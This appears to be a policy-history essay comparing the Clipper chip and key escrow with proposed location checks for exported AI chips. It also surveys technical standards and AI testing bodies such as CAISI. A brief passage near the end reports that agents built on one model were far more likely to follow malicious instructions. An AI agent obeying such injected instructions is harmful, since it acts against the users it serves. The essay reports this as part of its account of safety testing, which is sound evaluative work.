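NIST asked the public for comments in 1993 and received 320, of which two were favourable, according to Kehl and colleagues. Many commenters did not trust the government to hold the keys. Companies disliked having to buy chips from a single supplier. Others suspected that a voluntary chip would lead to a ban on all other encryption, which the FBI had favoured in a classified report the year before. The administration said in 1994 that it did not intend to restrict encryption within the United States.

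The plan's central weakness was that it was voluntary, so it would not catch criminals who used other encryption. At a 1994 hearing, Senator Patrick Leahy asked why any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code for which government agents held the keys. A compulsory system would have met his objection, but Congress was very unlikely to pass one. Officials could reply that many criminals are careless and use whatever telephone is at hand, so a chip in every ordinary telephone would still have helped. But the chip would only have become that common if ordinary buyers wanted it.

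In a March 1994 Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans, two-thirds said protecting the privacy of calls was more important than preserving wiretaps, and 80 per cent opposed the Clipper chip after being told about it. McCandlish (1994), of EFF, gladly circulated the result. Answers given just after an interviewer describes something depend heavily on the wording of the description, but the margin was large. An electronic petition against the chip also drew over 50,000 signatures at a time when few Americans were online.

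The Clipper chip did badly in polls and also sold poorly. A government briefing from February 1993, in the archive of the privacy group EPIC (1993), mentions 10,000 AT&T devices due by that April and a plan to buy 9,000 of them for about $9 million. No other company produced a full product with the chip. According to the caption of the photograph *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the device's only major customer, and most of its units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

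Price was part of the problem, since the telephone device sold for over $1,000. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives the initial price of a programmed chip as $26, which was modest for a telephone but high for a function that software was beginning to perform almost free. The government bought devices to start a market, as ARPA's spending had done for TCP/IP. But ARPA's contractors had to use TCP/IP and could copy the software ARPA had paid for at no charge, while each Clipper device cost another $1,000 and potential buyers could ignore it.

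### The 16-bit checksum

The chip could enforce escrow only if users had to send a genuine access field to make it work. The NSA gave Blaze a prototype computer card containing a related chip with the same kind of field, and agreed that he could publish what he found. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) reports that, in his tests, the card rejected fields from old sessions and fields with even one altered bit.

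But the receiving chip did not know the sender's unit key, so it could not check that the field held the right session key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which a random 128-bit string had one chance in 65,536 of passing. A user could test random strings on his own card until one passed, and then send that string in place of a real field. The other party's chip would accept it and the conversation would proceed normally, but police who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

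Each test took about 38 milliseconds on Blaze's card, so the average search of 65,536 tests took about 42 minutes. That was far too slow for setting up a telephone call but tolerable for email or stored files, and 60 cards working together would have needed under 45 seconds. Two people who were both willing to cheat could skip the search, because the receiver's card could generate its own field and feed it back to itself, so the sender never had to transmit one.

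One repair Blaze considered was to leave 16 bits of the session key out of the field and use the space to double the checksum to 32 bits. Police would have recovered the missing bits by trial in a few seconds, while a cheat's search on one card would have grown from 42 minutes to more than five years. The change would not have stopped pairs of users who cheated together. Blaze doubted that anyone could build a generally useful system that was immune to every such trick, because the wiretapper took no active part in the call and had to rely on a sealed chip in the suspect's hands.

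Blaze stressed that the flaw did not let outsiders read anyone's messages. NIST (1994) replied in June that the government had met its basic design objective and that key escrow was still the only technology that offered both security and lawful wiretaps. Someone determined to avoid the police had easier options, such as PGP, but the government had asked the public to accept the drawbacks of escrow in return for reliable access. Blaze had shown that a patient user could defeat that access and keep the strong cipher. The New York Times put the story at the top of its front page.

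### What ended escrow

Historians disagree about how much Blaze's paper mattered. Kehl and colleagues call it the "final death blow" to the chip. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people from government, industry and campaign groups in 2021, and none named the paper as the decisive reason that the wider escrow policy failed. The administration kept promoting escrow for three more years. Most interviewees, including Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the White House's encryption committee, gave most weight to the industry's warning that foreigners would not buy products if Washington held the keys.

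The interviewees were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and only about a fifth of the people the researchers approached agreed to talk. Still, the two accounts are compatible if the chip and the policy are considered separately. The chip was selling badly before Blaze published his paper, and the paper gave undecided buyers another reason not to buy it. The policy lasted as long as officials believed that some version of escrow could sell abroad.

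After Clipper, the administration tried to make escrow more attractive to business. In 1995 it proposed escrow for software with keys of up to 64 bits, which certified private companies would hold instead of federal agencies. In July 1996 it renamed the idea key recovery and presented it as a convenience for businesses, and that autumn it required companies to commit to key recovery in order to export 56-bit products. Opponents called the new versions Clipper II and Clipper III.

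In May 1997, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined what any such system would need, whoever held the keys. Its 11 authors included Diffie, Blaze and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher. Officials wanted to obtain keys for nearly all encrypted traffic without the user's knowledge, at any hour and within about two hours of asking. Meeting these demands would create another route to users' messages, which staff could misuse, and a store of keys that thieves and spies would want to steal. Well-designed systems delete each session key after use, so that someone who later steals a computer cannot read old messages. Key recovery would have forced them to keep the keys or some way to rebuild them. The paper also predicted "substantial sacrifices in security and greatly increased costs to the end-user",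 because thousands of companies, key holders and police forces in many countries would have to cooperate securely on a scale nobody had tried.

The paper did not show that key recovery was impossible, and officials could have accepted the risk in return for the intelligence. But they could not impose escrow on other countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, declined to endorse it in its 1997 guidelines on encryption. That October the European Commission warned that people who feared monitoring might stay offline. American companies bound by escrow would then have had to compete with European companies that were not.

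Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer during the Clipper debate, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had looked closely at the industry's claim about foreign customers. He suggested that the keys for products sold in Turkey could have been held there, under Turkish courts. This might have reassured the Turkish government, though probably not its critics. But the NSA would then have had to ask the Turkish government for help to spy on Turkey.

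The fears behind Clipper took a long time to come true. In 2010 American police carried out 3,194 wiretaps, met encryption in six and lost no evidence to it, according to figures Blaze cites. The number of cases rose into the hundreds later in the decade as messaging services adopted end-to-end encryption, so the FBI was wrong mainly about the timing. Investigators still had other methods, because messages are readable on the phones at each end.

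### The wiretap law that passed

While Clipper was failing, the FBI won passage of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in October 1994. The law requires telephone companies to design their networks so that they can isolate a customer's calls and deliver them to police who have a court order. The FBI had feared that digital switches would make it technically impossible to wiretap even unencrypted calls.

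CALEA bound companies that the FCC already regulated, that owned large fixed switches and that could not move abroad. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to existing equipment. The companies designed the changes themselves, and the FBI could not dictate the designs. Customers did not have to buy anything or change their habits, and a criminal could not avoid the law by choosing another American telephone company.

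Congress also left out of CALEA the issues that had defeated Clipper. A carrier does not have to decrypt messages unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that the requirements did not cover information services, such as email, online services like CompuServe, and internet access providers. This exemption resembled the FCC's older distinction between basic and enhanced services but served a new purpose. In 2005, the FCC extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network.

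CALEA succeeded in letting American police keep tapping ordinary calls, although carriers missed the original 1998 deadline by years. Its main drawback appeared much later. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government, had broken into American telephone and internet companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and might have reached the systems those companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed part of this, saying the hackers had taken many customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information that police had requested under court orders. The White House later said at least nine American companies were affected.

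A list of wiretap targets is valuable to a foreign spy service because it shows which of its agents the FBI suspects. The system CALEA requires gathers this information in a few places. But officials have not said that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, and the known methods were ordinary, such as stolen passwords and unrepaired flaws in network equipment. Hackers with that much access could have stolen call records even if CALEA had never passed. The intrusion is therefore strong evidence that mandated access attracts spies who are already inside a network, but weak evidence that it lets them in.

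A Greek case is stronger evidence against mandated access. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders secretly switched on the lawful interception software that the manufacturer had built into Vodafone's exchanges and used it to tap the mobile phones of about 100 people in Athens, including the prime minister.

In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, the kind of product Clipper was meant to prevent. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against intrusions, but it withdrew the ruling that November. Carriers must still maintain the wiretap systems that CALEA requires.

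### Finding a chip by timing its answer

The Commerce Department can refuse a licence to send AI chips to China, but it has few ways to learn what happens to chips it allows into other countries. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The Financial Times found that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said that spring there was no evidence of any diversion.

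In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and a bipartisan group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced it in the House. The bill would require exported AI chips to have some means of checking that they have not been diverted. It does not prescribe a method, but the best-known candidate estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel.

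A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves which chip is answering, and sends it back. The landmark measures the round-trip time. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time.

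Suppose an importer says a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in neighbouring Singapore gets a reply from it 10 milliseconds after sending a query. The signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore. It cannot be in Hainan, China's southernmost province, because Hainan is about 2,000 km away and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Nor can it be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

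The method works because a smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it. Radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, faster than light in fibre, but even over a perfect radio link, a 10-millisecond round trip would put the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark, well short of China. Chips in permitted locations will sometimes look too far away, because cables take detours and networks get busy, so the landmark repeats the test and keeps the fastest answer. The check is less useful near a border. Hanoi is under 200 km from China, so telling the two apart would require a landmark very close to the chip and answers within a millisecond or two.

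Estimates reported in Transformer suggest the check would be cheap. Researchers at Grunewald's institute thought the necessary software update might cost Nvidia less than $1 million. They expected the system to need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used ordinary rented cloud servers instead.

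Timing checks have limits that better engineering would not remove. If a smuggler disconnects a chip from the internet, the landmark receives no response. That is a useful warning, but chips also stop responding when they break or when a customer runs a closed network. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, a computer left behind in Malaysia could respond in its place. The check also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting its computing power.

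### Nvidia, China and the defence bill

Chinese officials reacted to American proposals for tracking chips before Congress had voted on them. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China, the Chinese internet regulator cited the proposals when it summoned the company to explain whether the H20 had "backdoor" security risks. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the chip.

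Nvidia answered on 5 August by stating that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and should never have them. Its chief security officer, David Reber, cited the Clipper chip as an example of how badly built-in government access turns out. Transformer points out that timing a signal needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and that the bill required neither. This answers Reber's argument well but may not satisfy a foreign buyer, because the original bill also told the Commerce Department to study further security mechanisms for later, and buyers could not know what Congress would add.

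China's reaction is also hard to interpret, because its government wants companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers anyway. A security complaint gave it a convenient reason to push them toward those suppliers.

American industry groups objected on practical grounds. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other groups asked a House committee to order a technical review before imposing "burdensome" tracking rules. In March 2026 the association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The sponsors had said from the start that the technology already existed.

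According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical requirements by saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. As a co-sponsor, Foster has an interest in the story, but one of Nvidia's own products supports his account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country they are in.

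On 1 December 2026, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would make foreign "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Imposing this on its own customers makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that such verification is infeasible. The company was under unusual pressure at the time. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee about export controls two days later. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) quotes lawmakers and campaigners who thought chip legislation was more likely to pass after press reports alleged that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent.

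The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In mid-November, the act was one of three chip measures senators were considering for their version of the 2027 bill. Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* on 18 November that negotiators would probably release the final text in December, so the provision was still undecided at the start of that month.

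The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is softer than the 2025 text. The 2025 bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to bring in the requirement. The committee's version allows a year, asks only for techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect, and lets Commerce choose among methods, including periodic visits to the buyer's site. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that a smuggler who expects an inspection can move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice. The committee's version also accepts statements from companies about where their chips are, but a shell company that plans to vanish has little reason not to sign a false one.

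### Reading calls and locating chips

| | Clipper chip | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| What was controlled? | Encryption of calls and data, so that police could read the contents | The location of exported AI chips |
| What gave the government leverage? | Its own purchases and permission to export | Export licences for chips that a few American companies design |
| Could people copy the product or get it elsewhere? | Yes, from free software and foreign companies | Nobody can copy a chip, and Huawei's are slower and scarcer |
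| What did it achieve, and what burdens did it impose? | Almost no adoption, and four years of argument | Not in force; the proposal alone drew suspicion in China |

Nvidia's comparison with Clipper is right about trust. Clipper's critics could not prove that Washington would misuse the keys, but they did not need to, because customers with other choices will avoid a product that makes them uneasy. Buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia may feel the same about a chip that reports to an American server, and if they do, Nvidia will lose more sales as Huawei's products improve. At present, though, these buyers have few good alternatives, and they already accept American licence conditions to get the chips.

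Mandated features also tend to have flaws that their designers missed. Blaze defeated the access field by using the chip's normal interface in an unexpected way, without opening the sealed hardware. People who attack location checks will probably also leave the hardware sealed and instead disconnect chips or relay answers. A badly written update that let outsiders send commands to every AI chip in a data centre would be much worse than a false location, so the code that answers a landmark should be unable to do anything else.

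Tracking AI chips differs from the Clipper chip in what the government would learn. A Clipper key opened private conversations, while a landmark records only that a certain chip is within a certain distance. Someone who stole every landmark's records could map data centres, most of which are already hard to hide, but would not get a customer's data or the weights of a model running on the chip.

The number of makers matters as much. Someone who disliked Clipper could download PGP, and nobody could have removed every other cipher from the market. A rule that bound Nvidia and a few other American designers would cover nearly all the chips that smugglers want. In this respect location checks are more like CALEA, which placed obligations on a small group of companies and not on their customers. Location checks also differ technically from Clipper. The Clipper wiretapper had to trust a sealed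 chip to send the right field, while a landmark takes part in the exchange, sends a new challenge each time and detects a missing reply.

Secrecy made Clipper's trust problem worse, because outsiders could not inspect its cipher, Skipjack, until the NSA published it in 1998. The government chose its next standard cipher, AES, in an open contest, and foreign companies adopted it readily. A published protocol for location checks would let a buyer in Malaysia confirm that the chip reveals only its identity and response time. Malaysia might also want to run the landmark servers on its territory, much as Baker imagined Turkey holding Turkish keys. The Commerce Department would then have to rely on local officials for measurements in one of the countries that smugglers have used most.

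## Technical standards: who wrote them and when they were followed

A location check for AI chips would work only if chip makers, landmark operators and foreign buyers all followed the same published specification, known as a technical standard. Such standards are written by standards bodies, whose members may be governments, companies or individuals. From the 1970s onwards, the United States government backed a family of network standards that lost out to competing ones, chose some encryption standards secretly and others openly, and tested commercial computers against its own security standard.

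### Agencies that bought OSI and used TCP/IP

In the 1970s, computers from different makers could seldom exchange data. In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes, began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of protocols for linking computers from any maker. European governments, state telephone monopolies and IBM's competitors supported it, partly because it could free customers from dependence on IBM. Many officials regarded TCP/IP as an American military stopgap.

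American officials agreed, and in 1988 NIST published the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), which listed the parts of OSI that federal agencies should buy. According to *GOSIP Overview*, the rule was "compulsory and binding" for new network purchases and major upgrades, and enforcement began on 15 August 1990. The Defense Department accepted OSI as a standard equal to TCP/IP. Even Vinton Cerf, TCP/IP's co-designer, helped prepare for the change. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) described to the internet's engineers how they would help bring OSI into their network.

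The rule required agencies to buy OSI products but not to use them, and agencies could buy other protocols as well. Many bought equipment that could handle both OSI and TCP/IP and ran TCP/IP on it. In 1995 NIST stopped requiring OSI and renamed the standard Profiles for Open Systems Internetworking Technologies. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec now lists it as withdrawn.

TCP/IP beat OSI mainly because people already used it. A university could immediately reach thousands of other sites with TCP/IP but very few with OSI. TCP/IP also came with Berkeley's version of Unix, and anyone could download the TCP/IP specifications for free, while ISO charged for its documents. OSI's committees often settled disputes between companies by including both sides' preferences in the standard as options, so two products could both follow OSI and still not work together. Governments wrote profiles such as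 GOSIP to fix this, but the profiles differed between countries.

In 1983 the Defense Department forced its sites to adopt TCP/IP by cutting off those that did not, but by 1990 no agency controlled enough of the network to do the same for OSI. Parts of the OSI effort survived, including X.509, the format of the certificates that still identify secure websites. The telephone authorities designed it for a directory service that hardly anyone used.

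### Rough consensus and running code

TCP/IP's standards came from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which began in 1986 as a meeting of 21 researchers working on government contracts. It has no members and takes no formal votes. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list. People take part as individuals, although their employers usually pay for their time. Someone posts a draft, which expires after six months unless the author revises it. The group's chair decides whether the group has reached "rough consensus", meaning it has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree. A steering group then reviews the result and publishes it as a numbered Request for Comments (RFC).

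For decades, a specification could not advance beyond the first stage until two teams had independently built versions that worked together. This requirement exposed ambiguities that a committee might miss when reading the specification.

The IETF's preference for working software grew stronger in 1992. Internet addresses were running short, and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a senior committee, proposed replacing the Internet Protocol with one based on an OSI protocol. Participants revolted, and the IETF moved the power to approve standards from the IAB to its steering group. David Clark of MIT summed up their view that summer when he rejected "kings, presidents, and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code".

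The American government helped pay for the IETF's secretariat well into the 1990s, but it did not make companies follow the IETF's standards. Companies followed them because customers would not buy a computer that could not connect to the internet. The IETF has had much less success with standards that mainly protect people other than those who adopt them. DNSSEC, for example, lets a computer check that the numerical address it receives for a domain name is genuine. The IETF first published it in 1997, yet fewer than one in twenty .com names use it. Signing a name is work for its owner, a mistake can take the site offline, and most of the benefit goes to visitors.

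### DES, AES and a generator with a back door

NIST and its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, adopted three encryption standards in quite different ways.

| | DES | AES | Dual_EC_DRBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard since | 1977 | 2001 | 2006 |
| Designers | IBM, with advice from the NSA | Two Belgian cryptographers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen | The NSA |
| How officials chose it | Two public calls, which produced one suitable cipher | A public contest among 15 ciphers | They published it alongside three alternatives, without a contest |
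| Designers' reasons | Secret until the 1990s | Published with the entry | Never fully explained |

The secrecy around DES made critics suspect the wrong part of it. A Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that a 56-bit key was enough and indirectly helped with the cipher's substitution tables, which scramble the data. Critics feared the tables hid a weakness. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new method for attacking ciphers and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. IBM's Don Coppersmith later revealed that the designers had known of the method in 1974 and kept quiet at the NSA's request.

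The real problem with DES was its short key, which critics spotted immediately. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every DES key in about 20 hours. In 1998, EFF's machine did a similar job for about one per cent of that price.

When NIST set out to replace DES in 1997, it asked cryptographers everywhere to submit ciphers and attack each other's. The winner had to be free for anyone to use. Entrants had good reason to look for flaws in rival designs, and at the first conference, in August 1998, some of them broke Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta. NIST cut the field to five a year later. At the last conference, in April 2000, Daemen and Rijmen's cipher, Rijndael, won an informal poll with 86 votes to 59 for the runner-up, and NIST chose it that October as the new standard, AES. The NSA reviewed the finalists but did not pick the winner. Companies around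 the world adopted AES, although an American agency had run the contest, and the NSA later approved it for top-secret data.

Dual_EC_DRBG generated random numbers that programs use to make keys. It used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. On such a curve, multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. In each round the generator took a secret number *r* and derived its output from *r*Q and its next internal state from *r*P.

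Suppose that whoever chose the points had first picked a secret number *d* and set P = *d*Q. That person could recover *r*Q from an output and multiply it by *d*:

*d* × (*r*Q) = *r* × (*d*Q) = *r*P

This gives the attacker the generator's next state, which is enough to predict every later output and the keys made from those outputs. The generator dropped 16 bits from each output, but the attacker could try all 65,536 possibilities. Nobody else could carry out this attack, because they could not find *d*.

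Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this danger publicly in 2007. They could not tell whether anyone had *d*. NIST kept the generator in the standard. In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. NIST then advised against using the generator and later removed it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Data Security's successor $10 million to make the generator the default in a software toolkit, though the company denied knowingly weakening its products.

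People who had not built the back door also used it. In 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, found that intruders had altered its firewall software, replacing the point Q with another whose secret number they presumably knew.

NIST published Dual_EC, and outsiders found the problem in about a year, but NIST did not have to act on their warning. An open contest gives critics much more influence than publication alone, because a design with an unexplained weakness will probably lose to one without. Dual_EC was also far slower than its three alternatives and would have struggled in any contest.

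This later hurt the NSA. In 2018 ISO rejected two of its ciphers, Simon and Speck, after delegates from several allied countries said they did not trust the agency. NIST went back to open contests to choose ciphers meant to resist quantum computers. In 2022 academics broke one of the candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core, while NIST was still evaluating it.

### Engineers against weak keys and wiretaps

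In August 1996, while the Clinton administration was promoting key recovery, the IAB and IESG (1996) publicly opposed export controls, limits on key length, key escrow and bans on encryption. They published their statement as RFC 1984, a number they picked as a reference to George Orwell's *1984*.

Some of its arguments were new to the debate. If two hostile governments each demanded weak encryption, a company operating in both countries would have to use encryption that both could break. If a government held copies of people's signing keys, it could forge their signatures, and a defendant could claim that it had. Criminals could also encrypt a message with their own cipher, then disguise it by encrypting it again with the escrowed one.

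In December 1998 the engineers repeated their position in IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), which deplored the new Wassenaar limits. In September 2015, when officials were again asking for access to encrypted messages, IESG's *Document Action* (2015) raised RFC 1984 to Best Current Practice, the IETF's label for its formal policies.

But the IETF did not follow RFC 1984 at first. Its 1999 TLS standard kept weak encryption modes because of American export law, which RFC 1984 had condemned, and the FREAK attack later exploited those modes.

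CALEA already required American telephone companies to make wiretaps possible, and in 1999 some engineers asked whether the IETF should design wiretap functions into protocols for internet telephony. After a long argument, the IETF decided against it. RFC 2804 (May 2000) explained that the IETF writes standards for the whole world, while wiretap laws differ between countries, and that wiretap functions make a protocol more complicated and so harder to secure. RFC 2804 took no position on whether wiretapping was right, and it encouraged companies that built such functions to publish the designs so that others could look for flaws.

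RFC 2804 kept wiretapping out of the IETF's standards, but carriers still had to comply with interception laws. American and European telecommunications bodies therefore wrote the specifications instead, and Cisco published its own design in 2004.

### The Orange Book

In the 1970s the US Air Force wanted computers that could hold secret files while also serving people who had no clearance to read them. The Defense Department first paid contractors to build such machines. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner 2015) traces how the department decided late in the decade to test products that companies were already selling instead. It considered putting the testing centre at what is now NIST but gave it to the NSA in 1981, and in 1983 the centre published its criteria in an orange cover. Lipner reviewed drafts of the criteria and later ran Microsoft's programme for secure software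 development.

The Orange Book rated systems from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system gave each user a separate login and recorded what they did. From B1 upwards, systems labelled files by classification and stopped programs from copying secret data to places where people with lower clearance could read it. An A1 system also needed a mathematical proof about its design.

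Testing was slow even by the National Computer Security Center's own account. Its mid-1990s document *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions* gives about one year for a C2 or B1 product. That year began only after a team of about five had spent a week or more checking that the company was ready. The centre suggested doing this check eight months before a product's release, so even a well-prepared company would get its rating about four months after the product went on sale. Anderson and Fuloria say in *Certification and Evaluation* that evaluations often took two to three years and that certified products always lagged behind the market. The figures probably differ because the centre had introduced the readiness check to shorten the process, and because its estimate left out the preparation.

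Much of the delay came from arguments over what the criteria meant. One contributor to the programme's online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". An early draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF security software as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 the evaluators gave it only C1. People at the time believed this was because new files could contain remnants of deleted ones. Evaluators also asked for design documents that the criteria barely mentioned, so companies hired people to write them.

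Lipner's figures add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat tests of the same product. The government charged no fee, but Smith's *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations* reports that one company informally put the total cost of a B1 evaluation at $2.5 million. Smith gives about $1 million as the accepted figure for a roughly comparable European evaluation.

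The Orange Book expected customers to demand the higher ratings, but few did. Digital Equipment cancelled its most secure system in 1990 because too few people wanted it. A naval experiment had found that a message system using the model behind the higher ratings was almost unusable. In 1987 the government set a more modest goal, "C2 by '92", and required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Smith says that Britain enforced its rule on buying evaluated products and the United States did not. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that nothing required the Defense Department to buy only evaluated security products.

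Lipner thinks the programme did more harm than good, because it drew researchers and companies into work that customers never used. He concedes that it may have raised the minimum level of security. Most large companies got C2 ratings for their operating systems, and the features that C2 required are now common, though they might have become common anyway.

### Its replacement

Governments replaced the Orange Book partly because the centre accepted only American companies. European countries had set up their own scheme, and a company that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic had to pass two evaluations. In 1999 the Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced both schemes. Commercial laboratories did most of the testing, as they had in Europe, and the companies being tested paid them.

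This shortened the queue but created a conflict of interest, because a company could choose the laboratory most likely to pass its product. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, however many flaws later appeared in the products it had approved. Companies could also narrow what the laboratory tested. Windows NT, for example, passed an evaluation for diskless workstations, a configuration few customers used.

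From July 2002, American agencies had to buy evaluated products for national security systems. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, found that evaluation uncovered flaws in nearly every product and led to two or three fixes on average. But 10 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products complained that the approved versions were out of date, and nobody had measured whether the scheme improved security. In FCW's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco manager said that a product could be obsolete by the time it was approved. In 2014 the officials running the American scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems, which had been the Orange Book's main focus, were not worth their cost. They limited the scheme to narrow tests of particular features.

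### Why companies follow a standard

Companies adopt interoperability standards, which let products work together, because they lose customers if their products are incompatible. With a safety standard, the company pays to comply but much of the benefit goes to others, so most companies comply only if a law, a large buyer or an insurer makes them. CALEA was a law, and the British rule on evaluated products came from a buyer. Anderson and Fuloria give an older example backed by insurers, Underwriters' Laboratories, which William Merrill founded in 1894 and which tested fire doors and extinguishers for the insurance industry. Insurers wanted accurate tests because they paid for fire damage.

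A certificate backed by none of these may attract untrustworthy companies. Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study by Ben Edelman of websites carrying a privacy seal from TRUSTe, an industry scheme. These sites were more than twice as likely to be malicious as randomly chosen ones, presumably because a seal cost less than good behaviour.

Laws and large buyers do not fully explain which standards were followed. GOSIP had both a law and a very large buyer behind it and still failed. Following it would have meant leaving the network that everyone else was using, and agencies did not comply. Companies adopted AES, a security standard, although most of them had no duty to use it. They had their own reasons to, since two computers need the same cipher to communicate and a bank with a weak cipher risks its own money.

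A safety measure spreads most easily as part of something people already need in order to connect. Between 2014 and 2018, for example, browser makers, which every website depends on, began to warn users about unencrypted pages, and a non-profit started issuing free encryption certificates. Most of the web soon switched to encryption without a law requiring it.

### AI standards in late 2026

AI developers have already adopted one interoperability standard quickly. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a foundation that several companies support. The first version did not specify how a remote tool should check who was connecting to it. The designers added that in March 2025, so interoperability came before security, as it did on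 the early internet.

Standards for testing dangerous abilities have no such natural demand. The table puts the four questions to the main bodies that work on them.

| Body | What it covers | Source of leverage | How a developer can avoid it | Results and burdens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | Tests of models' abilities and safeguards | Voluntary agreements | Decline to take part | Tests of American and Chinese models; no power to stop a release |
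| CEN and CENELEC, European standards bodies | Quality and risk management for high-risk uses of AI | The EU's AI Act | Prove compliance another way | Missed the original 2025 deadline |
| EU code of practice | Safety, transparency and copyright for general-purpose models | The AI Act, with fines | Refuse to sign, but still obey the Act | Most large Western developers signed; Meta refused |
| Company-led bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Shared methods for testing and safeguards | Reputation | Leave or never join | Published guidance; members judge themselves |

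CAISI is the closest American successor to the Orange Book's testing centre. The Commerce Department created it in June 2025 from the AI Safety Institute, which had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic the year before. CAISI doesn't need the developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. It needs the developer's cooperation to test a private model. The executive order of June 2026 left it to the NSA's director to decide which models to review. The Defense Department had similarly preferred the NSA for computer security in 1981.

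An evaluation that took a year would be useless for models that developers replace every few months. The June order allows 30 days, which is enough to run a fixed set of tests but not to study a model in the depth the Orange Book's evaluators wanted. Smith found that 38 per cent of security evaluations since 1987 were of products already tested. AI testing will involve far more repetition, so the tests need to be inexpensive to rerun, and some can be automated.

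AI testing also shares a problem with the Windows NT workstation without disks, which is that the setup tested may differ from the one customers use. A model's abilities depend on the tools and instructions it gets, and customers may give it better ones than the testers did. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but failing to get it to do so is much weaker evidence that it can't. The Orange Book listed the features an evaluator should find, but there is no agreed list of the abilities that make a model unsafe.

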